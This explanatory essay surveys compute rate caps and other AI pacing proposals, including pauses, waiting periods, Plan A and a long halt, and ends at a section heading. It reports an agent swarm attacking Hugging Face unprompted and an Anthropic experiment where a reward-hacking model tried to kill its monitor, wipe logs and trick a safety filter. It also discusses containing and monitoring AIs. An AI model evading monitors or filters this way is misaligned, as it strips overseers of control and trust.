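# Using the time that compute rate caps on AI would buy

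## What a compute rate cap slows down and what it leaves unlimited

A compute rate cap limits how many operations per second an artificial intelligence system may use. Rules that mention computing power usually count total operations instead. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A rate cap does not limit the total, so a system under the cap can still finish a long calculation, but it finishes later. The delay gives people and their institutions more wall-clock time, measured in days and years.

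Compute is the calculation that AI chips do. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of calculation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. The same chip's FLOP/s can differ tenfold or more depending on how precise the numbers are. For this reason, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that proposes a rate cap, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants 16-bit arithmetic to be the standard.

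Developers use compute in training, when they adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and in inference, when they run the finished model to get outputs. Training the leading models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. For inference, Aguirre estimates, very roughly, that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text at human speed. A limit on total training compute restricts how large a model anyone can build, while a limit on inference speed restricts how fast the finished model works. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate powers that a government may need. They point out that once a dangerous model exists, restrictions on training matter less and restrictions on inference matter more.

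### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building AI that acts on its own and matches or exceeds top human experts at nearly every mental task. *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of his essay, proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computation a system uses to produce outputs. Both are starting figures that authorities could adjust. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

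The speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is at least ten thousand times what a model needs to keep up with human text. By Aguirre's conversion, it corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips doing inference, at about a thousand chips per 10^18 FLOP/s. But systems that reason at length before answering use far more computation. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of a reasoning test that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's pace, o3 would have had to run at about the maximum speed the cap allows.

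Aguirre's first reason for limiting speed as well as size is control. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does. Even with good managers and honest reports, she cannot keep up. Speed is also a stand-in for ability, since many systems do better when they can spend more compute on a problem, and officials can measure FLOP/s far more easily than intelligence. Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He expects the whole plan to give humanity "valuable time" as a further benefit, but its main purpose is to keep certain systems from existing at all.

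What the cap limits depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre defines the rate as the compute used to produce an output divided by the time since the previous output. That compute includes the work of any other AI whose results fed into the output, unless a human significantly changed those results first. A thousand AI agents passing work to one another therefore count together, and their operators cannot escape the cap by calling them a thousand systems. Agents working on unrelated jobs count separately, and the cap does not limit how many of them a company or a country may run.

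### Rate multiplied by time

A project that needs *W* FLOP of work and runs at a rate of *r* FLOP/s takes *t* = *W* / *r* seconds. For example, a project might need 10^26 FLOP, which is a great deal of computing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models with training runs above that size by 2026.

| Rate | Time to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
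| 10^21 FLOP/s | 28 hours |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre's cap) | 11.6 days |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 116 days |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (Aguirre's reporting threshold) | 3.2 years |

Every row of the table assumes the same amount of work. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the project would finish before most parliaments could schedule a hearing on it. At 10^18 FLOP/s, it would take 3.2 years, long enough for a full parliamentary session with committees, evidence and a vote. That is still slightly less time than the European Union's AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force, which was about three and a half years by Aguirre's count.

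So the cap in the row that leaves time for legislation is a hundred times lower than the one Aguirre proposes. A system running continuously at his proposed 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, and then hits his limit on total computation unless people have intervened and reworked the inputs. At these initial values, the rate cap can therefore stretch the largest permitted calculation to roughly four months, and a delay of years would require a much lower cap.

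The formula also assumes that the project runs on one system and that *W* stays fixed. If a developer can split the project among *n* unconnected systems, each at the cap, the time falls to *W* / (*n* × *r*). Better algorithms reduce *W*, so a cap that officials never tighten delays a project less each year. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the 10^26 FLOP project, a team that started it two years later would need only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 10^18 FLOP/s it would finish in six months instead of 3.2 years.

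### Slower action and slower research

A cap on running speed can slow what AI systems do in the world, such as writing code, making trades and probing networks. It can also slow the research that produces better AI. The two effects may differ in size, and people who want more time may need one much more than the other. For example, an operator trying to stop a misbehaving agent needs it to act slowly, while a legislature drafting a law for next year's models needs those models to arrive later.

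The worked example applies almost directly to action, which takes a hundred times as long at a hundredth of the speed. Research is less simple. In the economic model of a leading AI company in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the speed of capability research is proportional to research compute raised to a power. In Gan's main scenario the power is one half, so cutting research compute to a hundredth slows research only tenfold, for a given quality of AI assistant. Better models also speed up the work on their successors in his model, so delaying one generation also delays the next. The tenfold figure is not a measurement, because it depends on his assumption that the power is one half.

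Another gap is that Aguirre's speed limit applies only to inference. It would slow an AI system that designs experiments and reads the results, but he limits training runs only by their total compute. A developer could train as fast as its chips allowed if the run stayed below 10^27 FLOP. To slow training, a government would have to extend the rate cap to it.

### Pauses, waiting periods and limits on research compute

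Most of the current argument about slowing AI concerns mechanisms other than a rate cap. The umbrella term is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing how fast development goes and complains that few people say how they would do it. The proposed mechanisms differ from a rate cap in ways that matter for evidence.

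A pause is a temporary stop to work that makes AI more capable. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a version in which the government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Existing models would keep running at full speed, perhaps on more chips than before. This is nearly the reverse of a cap on inference speed, which lets research continue but allows no system to run fast. Aguirre's plan begins with a narrower pause, in which the US government asks companies to stop new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP.

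Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause but argues for "speed limits" on self-improving AI. The phrase, from Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, refers to a waiting period rather than a limit on FLOP/s. For a fixed time after a new model is trained, nobody may use it to improve later models. The proposed wait is perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic itself will try 14, as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the longer wait to delay the main milestones by months, not years. During the wait, the company can still sell the new model to the public and run it at any speed. The AI Futures Project regards that as an advantage, because society would encounter each model before it was used to develop its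 successor.

A limit on research compute restricts the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit of 15 percent, with an independent auditor checking the accounts. A related measure, the compute floor, sets minimum shares for other uses such as safety research. Because both are shares, the absolute amounts grow with the company's total compute. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 60 percent of its compute to 15 percent, and its total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario. After a year, it uses as much compute for capability research as it did before the cut. A cap in FLOP/s stays the same unless someone raises it.

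### State hazard and step hazard

More time is not automatically safer. Gan bases his model on a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is danger that builds up with each month that AI of a given ability exists. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable AI, however long the advance takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. A collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is another year in which it can happen.

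If the same advance takes more months, people spend longer exposed to state hazard, and the step hazard is as large as before. During a pause nobody advances to a more capable AI, so only the state hazard grows. In Gan's accounting, a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). In an invented example, state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard of reaching the next level of AI is 0.5. If the advance takes 12 months, *H* is 0.62 and the probability is 46 percent. If it takes 24 months with nothing else changed, *H* is 0.74 and the probability rises to 52 percent. The delay lowers the probability only if people use the extra time to reduce the hazards. If they use it well enough to halve both hazards over the whole period, *H* is 0.37 and the probability falls to 31 percent.

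How much harm an idle delay does depends on the size of the state hazard, the risk that builds up while we wait. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he considered this risk low in a world before advanced AI, compared with the risk of the step to superintelligence. Now that advanced AI exists, the state hazard also includes whatever existing AI agents might do.

Gan counts state hazard by the month, but his model does not cover how a rate cap could change that hazard. A capped system does less in a month than an uncapped one, so if danger depends more on the number of actions than on the number of days, the cap could lower the monthly hazard while adding months. The reduction would be smaller if companies responded to the cap by running more systems in parallel.

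### What people want the time for

Advocates of slowing down name three uses for the time, one of which is acting on warning signs. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the episode as a reason to slow down before more capable systems behave the same way. A waiting period would only delay the agents' successors, while a rate cap would also slow the agents during the incident.

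Another is to let institutions adapt. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Anthropic has asked for the world to have an option to slow or pause "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this passage with some suspicion, because the company's revenue would continue through a pause.

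The remaining use of the extra time is alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers increasingly rely on AI for this work, and a rate cap that covers every system slows the AI that tests and studies other models as well as the AI that builds them. Unlike a compute floor, a uniform rate cap doesn't move chips to safety research. Unless the cap exempts safety work, the extra time helps most with the research that humans do themselves.

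## The case that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk

The best-known early request for extra time was for only six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Smaller projects could continue, and companies could keep selling and studying their existing models. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium.

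They also wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, watermark synthetic content and establish liability for the harm that AI causes. They would also help set up auditing, public funding for safety research, and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption.

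That is a lot to do in six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days after the letter, conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer". The institute mainly hoped that the call for a pause would build political will for that work and that companies would stop racing for long enough to agree on a safer way to proceed, but no leading lab paused.

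### Models worth studying

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalls the objection it always met: "what would you do with the extra time?" Officials could have used the time to write rules, but alignment researchers had little to work on. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so nobody could study those failures in them or test a remedy. Amodei compares trying to do so to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

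He now favors slowing down because the models have changed. He calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong otherwise. He argues that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and developers used the time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The extra time would have to come before models reach those levels, and companies would have to spend it on alignment rather than on new products.

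An Anthropic experiment from the same month shows the kind of behavior researchers could study with more time. Researchers deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring that they knew a model could cheat. By the end, 40 percent of the model's attempts involved some form of cheating, according to the Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. The researchers then gave it a hard mathematical proof to write while a monitor watched for one particular cheat. The newsletter writer Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes what followed. When the model failed to find an honest proof, it issued commands to kill the monitor and wipe the log. After a safety filter blocked those commands, it tried to trick the filter into approving them. It tried to get round the controls in 38 percent of sessions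 with one prompt and in 86 percent with a more aggressive one. Before this training, the figures were 0 and 2 percent.

A model from 2023 could hardly have failed in this way, because it could not work alone for long enough. Researchers can now produce the failure on demand and measure whether a remedy lowers the 86 percent figure. That supports Amodei's point that there is something to study, but it does not show how long a remedy will take to find, or whether one that works on this model will work on a much stronger one.

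Amodei also thinks there is little time left. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it is helping to build its own successors. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If that is the critical level he has in mind, an extra year or two would give people two to five times as long to prepare.

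### Four uses for the time

Amodei names four kinds of work that would benefit: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation.

Operational excellence, as Ball summarizes it, covers monitoring models, keeping them inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and removing faults from training data and training tasks. Anthropic has had incidents of its own, and Vonk reports that the company admitted letting some broken training tasks through its filters. It called its filtering "reasonably diligent, but not well enough". Engineers already know how to do much of this work, so this is where a few extra months would most clearly help.

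Alignment here means training models to behave as intended, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside them. Amodei likens interpretability to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain, but he admits that the scan does not always give a clear answer and that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on. He estimates that a focused effort could improve this understanding a great deal in one to two years. That matches the length of the delay he hopes for, but it is one executive's judgment about research whose results nobody can schedule. Even after a great improvement, researchers might still understand only a small fraction of what happens inside models.

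Evaluators need a wider range of tests because more capable models are better at appearing aligned while hiding problems. Slower AI progress helps even if evaluators work no faster, because a test that exposes problems in today's models stays useful for longer when the models that could evade it arrive later.

Ball objects that all four kinds of work on the list produce knowledge that stays inside the company. Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a company that has gained a year is using it well. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators for this purpose, people from outside organizations such as the AI testing group METR who would have much the same access as employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes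 work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has committed to this. Vonk writes that it may remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material from what the evaluators publish, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavorable.

The rest of Amodei's plan depends on other companies and governments. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would require the US government to relax antitrust law. He also wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, though he considers the strongest version unlikely. He argues that if the companies slow down together, they can do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead over China.

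Everyone would keep training models under this plan. Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay (quoted by Lifland). Anthropic has since announced its 14-day waiting period, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed a delay in training. The extra year or two would therefore have to come from everyone working more slowly, and a compute rate cap on research is one way to achieve that.

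Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to the September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic who has spent years dissecting technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Someone could share his objection about who controls the delay and still think the delay worthwhile. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate.

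### Why time matters even if AI does the work

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, starts from the premise that safety work takes time. At each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the AI they build next will not destroy humanity. AI companies hope to hand much of their alignment research to AI, which might do years of work in weeks. Carlsmith also wants AI to do this research, because human researchers are "too scarce and slow", but he thinks the amount of time AI has would still matter even if it did nearly all the work.

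Developers are ready for a new generation of AI only if they finish making it safe by the time it arrives, and this has to hold for every generation. Suppose, as an invented example, that the next generation is 6 months away and making it safe takes 18 months. If AI assistance triples the speed of safety research, the safety work takes 6 months and finishes just in time. But if the same assistance also triples the speed of capability research, the next generation arrives in 2 months and the safety work finishes 4 months late. Slowing capability research enough to delay that generation by 4 months would close the gap.

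With other numbers, the same reasoning implies that two extra years would not be enough. If *S* is still 60 months after all the help that AI can give, and *T* is 6, a two-year delay leaves the work half finished. Carlsmith's argument therefore shows that extra time can be decisive, but Amodei's belief that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk also depends on a judgment about the size of the gap between *S* and *T*.

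Carlsmith writes that if people reject restraint altogether but admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by holding AI back, then for those scenarios "our plan is to die". He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be using a lot of restraint already, even though this delays the benefits of safe AI.

Carlsmith's doubts are practical. Governments can find and count chips, which come from a very specific supply chain, but they can't easily see someone inventing a better algorithm. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the restrictions can do more. A rate cap has the same weakness, because better algorithms make every chip outside the cap more useful to its owner. Carlsmith also thinks that a plain halt, which he calls "red-lighting", is simpler to design than a system that lets alignment research continue and requires some authority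 to approve each further step. That authority would have to evaluate advanced systems, which might be hard to do unless countries shared their algorithms and other secrets. But if a halt doesn't last long, the question of how to approve further steps becomes urgent anyway. He also fears that restraint could concentrate power or unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments.

For these reasons, he thinks it is especially important to have the option to slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. He calls this "building the brakes".

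### The option to buy time

Many people inside the AI companies also want a way to slow AI development. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that capabilities would then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and supervise AI more closely.

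The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing everyone down together, but they did not ask for a slowdown to begin. They explained that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks these tools. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Amodei, several of his co-founders and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, later counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

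So many signatures are good evidence that people close to the work think they may need more time. They are weaker evidence of how much, because the employees named no figure, and someone who thinks ten years are necessary could sign as readily as Amodei did. The personal comments better explain why they want the time. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up when models that raise the stakes appear every couple of weeks. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, writes that "going slower would give us much-needed time to make it go well", but that nobody is willing to stop alone. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of Inherent, argues that for society to benefit from AI, people have to understand the many ways in which they use these systems together, and that this understanding takes time. Faster research would not entirely solve that problem,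 because researchers have to wait for people to live with the technology.

### A year in emergency mode

Eighteen months before the employees' statement, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware to buy time. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay about speeding up defensive and decentralized technology, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. According to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, in *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), this was his second strategy for AI safety, after rules that make users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for it. In December 2025 he argued that building the ability to pause later would be more useful than slowing AI by banning new data centers.

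The soft pause resembles a rate cap in that computation continues at a tenth or a hundredth of its former speed. But it limits the world's total computing power, while a rate cap limits each system, so a company could not get around the pause by running more systems in parallel. Gan's main scenario assumes that the speed of capability research scales with the square root of computing power, so a 90 percent cut would slow research to about a third of its speed and a 99 percent cut to a tenth. Two years of the soft pause would then contain two to eight months of ordinary progress, a gain of roughly 16 to 22 months.

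Buterin thinks so short a time can be enough because people work differently in an emergency. He argues that a year of emergency effort can be worth a century of complacent work. That ratio is better read as rhetoric than as an estimate, but his argument works only if the ratio is large. At one hundred to one, people could waste half the year getting organized and still do fifty years' worth of complacent work, while at two to one, even a full year would give them only two years' worth. The value of the delay then depends far more on how people use it than on whether it lasts one year or two. Amodei's estimate for interpretability depends on a similar but milder assumption, that the effort is focused.

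The soft pause would at least begin at a time that favors such an effort, because governments would use it after warning signs had frightened them, and the sudden loss of most of the world's computing power would itself be hard to ignore. Officials might set a standing rate cap in ordinary times, and its effects would be gradual, so people might treat the added months like any others. Anyone who applies Buterin's argument to a rate cap has to explain what would put people into emergency mode.

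His proposal also conflicts somewhat with Amodei's. The experiments in Amodei's gold mine need chips, and under a soft pause alignment researchers would have to share between 1 and 10 percent of the world's compute with every other user. Unless governments reserved some of it for safety work, humans would do most of the emergency work. The idle chips would also still be available when the pause ended. Carlsmith worries about such overhangs because a society that has not adapted could face the built-up progress all at once. People would therefore have to finish the emergency year's work before the chips were turned back on.

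## The case that many years are needed and a short delay should secure a longer one

An extra year or two helps little if making advanced AI safe takes ten. The AI Futures Project's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. Lifland, replying for the group on December 1, 2026, reads Amodei as thinking that the United States can make the risks very small mostly by slowing down at home. The group thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so both countries would probably have to slow down together. It doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. That judgment already accounts for the companies' plans, which Lifland calls nebulous, to speed up safety research with AI.

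The group would therefore spend the first months of delay on diplomacy. It wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead, while the United States looked for ways to slow China. Under this plan, a short delay can succeed even if alignment researchers learn little from it, as long as it ends in an agreement.

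Treaties can also take years to negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the START treaty on nuclear arms followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. At that pace, a two-year pause would end with seven years of talks still to go. Either frightened governments would have to negotiate several times faster, or the United States would have to keep the slowdown going while talks continued.

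In August, the AI Futures Project suggested how to extend the slowdown after a stopgap pause. The government could require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Alternatively, it could impose a waiting period of perhaps nine months. Eventually, independent assessors would hold each company to a maximum level of risk, for example less than 1 percent existential risk a month. A government planning for a decade would need a much stricter limit than that, because a steady risk of 1 percent a month compounds to 11 percent over one year and 70 percent over ten.

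### Plan A, phase by phase

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project described the agreement it hopes for in *AI 2040*, a scenario that its six authors present as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without their proposed policy, Plan A, but with it the world waits until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the six, told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

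| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Countries declare their AI chips and stop training new models while they negotiate | The US and Chinese governments, then others |
| After the deal | Chips move into monitored data centers, and companies publish their research | Chip makers, AI companies, and inspectors from both countries |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a ceiling on capability that rises in step in both countries | Existing AI companies, with the two governments setting the ceiling |
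| Mid-2030s | Capabilities stop rising at about the level of the best human experts, and alignment research takes over | AI systems in guarded data centers, with other AIs and people watching them |
| About 2040 | AIs that people have become certain are aligned take over some powers of government, and superintelligence follows | Governments and the aligned AIs |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how the phases fit together in a deal that has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so the two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centers use. They would find 98.5 percent, by the scenario's estimate. Equipment to monitor what the chips do would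 take another one to two years to develop, so unless engineers started beforehand, a one-year delay could end before inspectors had anything to install.

Companies would also have to publish their algorithms and training methods. This openness should speed up safety science and expose dangerous practices, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. The finished models would stay closed, because a secret project could use a leaked one to catch up.

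Most of the safety work would happen in the mid-2030s. The AIs might not be fully aligned by then, so safety would depend on containing them. They would run in data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from rival companies and countries would check their work and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers would first try to get the AIs to do honest alignment research instead of faking it, and then set billions of them to work. Astral Codex Ten mentions tens of billions of researcher-years.

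Plan A therefore uses a lot of compute during the years it gains. A strict rate cap would suit the plan only if officials exempted the alignment work and could tell it apart from capability research.

### Why Plan A does not simply stop

The scenario also considers a complete halt, called Plan S, but raises the worry that it would collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A long halt would also give cheats more time. By the scenario's calculation, a country hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would bring dangerous training runs within reach of a university laboratory, and nobody could then verify a deal. Astral Codex Ten adds that a world without advanced AI still faces nuclear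 war and engineered pandemics. These considerations point to a delay of a decade or two.

One author estimates a roughly 35 to 40 percent risk that the deal will dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years, though the estimate is very uncertain. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 40 percent chance of lasting ten years in working order and a 15 percent chance of lasting twenty. Those odds are bad for a halt lasting decades, but also for Plan A, which needs about ten years.

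The reply is that Plan A would have achieved more by the time it failed. Five years in, AIs as good as top experts might have done a lot of alignment research, whereas a halt would have left people with the AIs they started with. But the countries would also resume their race with stronger AIs and far more chips. To address this, the scenario puts China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to stop the other from seizing them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports Larsen's view that building these data centers is wise only if secret projects are a serious threat and both the monitoring and the mutual destruction are reliable.

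The same summary quotes the authors' rule for choosing between the plans, which is that people should prefer the halt if they think a deal would be stable and that more capable AIs would add little to safety or be too dangerous. The authors are uncertain, but they lean toward Plan A because they think even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Some supporters of a halt also object to Plan A's outcome. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls handing power to AI in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent", an objection that would remain even if the AI were shown to be safe.

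### A halt of potentially decades

Lifland's example of Plan S is the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They write that a five-year halt might be substantially less risky than the current race but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that can last a long time, and world leaders could still decide later that a shorter halt was acceptable.

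A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. This limit on operations per second is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worth trying. Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take them two years.

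That protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued for a decade, the same 16 chips could match the two-year run in about 18 minutes. The coalition would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The institute thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. A rate cap meant to last for many years would need similar restrictions or regular tightening.

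During the halt, people could keep using existing AI, and companies could keep developing specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Alignment researchers would work without a deadline, while governments dealt with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do the alignment research quickly, because early systems might not be good enough and more capable ones might be dangerous before they had solved anything. Plan A allows that danger in the mid-2030s and relies on guarded data centers to contain it.

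That leaves most of the work to humans, who work slowly. People at the institute have hoped that a delay would allow time for human cognitive enhancement, so that smarter researchers could make faster progress on alignment. The main text of the 2025 agreement does not mention this idea or propose any particular way to speed up the research. It argues for a long halt on the grounds that the problem is difficult and caution is needed.

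### Slowing down in fog

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, would also stop. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, he thought the proposal amounted to slowing to about 50 km/h. When Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period, he revised the figure to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, which would make the waits total 84 days, but he thinks six may be far too generous.

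If the driver can see nothing, Häggström is right that slowing down only postpones the fall. At 50 km/h, the car takes 1.8 times as long to reach the edge as it does at 90. But a driver who can see a little way ahead gains much more, because braking distance at 50 km/h is less than a third of what it is at 90. Amodei is in effect betting that testing and interpretability will reveal some of the danger ahead, and that companies will stop when they see it. Häggström's argument is strongest against very small reductions in speed, which would help little even in light fog.

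Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion in 2023. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He thought adequate protection would require information security that might take years to build and scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule, so "even decades might or might not be enough time to prepare". Developers at the time had no AI that could do much alignment research, so preparation may take less time than he suggested if AI can now help with that research.

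Karnofsky was less sure about a partial pause. He feared that if governments banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms improve, progress after the ban could be extraordinarily fast.

### What would count as being ready

Critics of a long halt argue that supporters should say what the extra time is for. If some process has to outrun AI, supporters should name it and say whether speeding it up would be easier than slowing AI down. Plan A answers this by assigning work to each phase and treating the likely collapse of the deal as a deadline. Scher and colleagues can reply that in a complete halt the process has nothing to outrun, so any steady progress on alignment, however slow, would eventually be enough if the agreement held. But this reply depends on how long the agreement would hold, which they admit is hard to predict.

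They do give conditions for ending the halt but leave the details open. Alignment researchers might need a several-year record of solving problems in their field and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the new systems. Leaders could add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

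An outsider could check the record and the controls. The consensus would be harder to reach, because researchers would have to agree about systems nobody had built, using evidence from much weaker ones. Each requirement about jobs or power would also give leaders another reason to keep the halt after the technical work was done.

Karnofsky's condition was more modest. He would have ended the pause once people knew how to advance a certain distance with negligible risk of catastrophe, then paused again before going further. He thought such a series of steps and pauses could plausibly last decades. His approach doesn't require proving anything about superintelligence in advance, but someone has to decide at every step what risk counts as negligible.

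The AI Futures Project wants to wait until people know "with high confidence" how to build dangerous AIs safely. It doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, and the 2040 date comes from a story. Astral Codex Ten would accept a wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs of 2040 said they needed that long to be sure about superintelligence. The blog argues that waiting would be much less risky by then because aligned AIs would control such things as nuclear launches.

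Scher and colleagues accept that their halt might end before anyone had met the conditions. If leaders came to believe that a secret project was close to superintelligence, they would have to weigh the danger of that project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

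## The case that the time would be wasted or cost more than it returns

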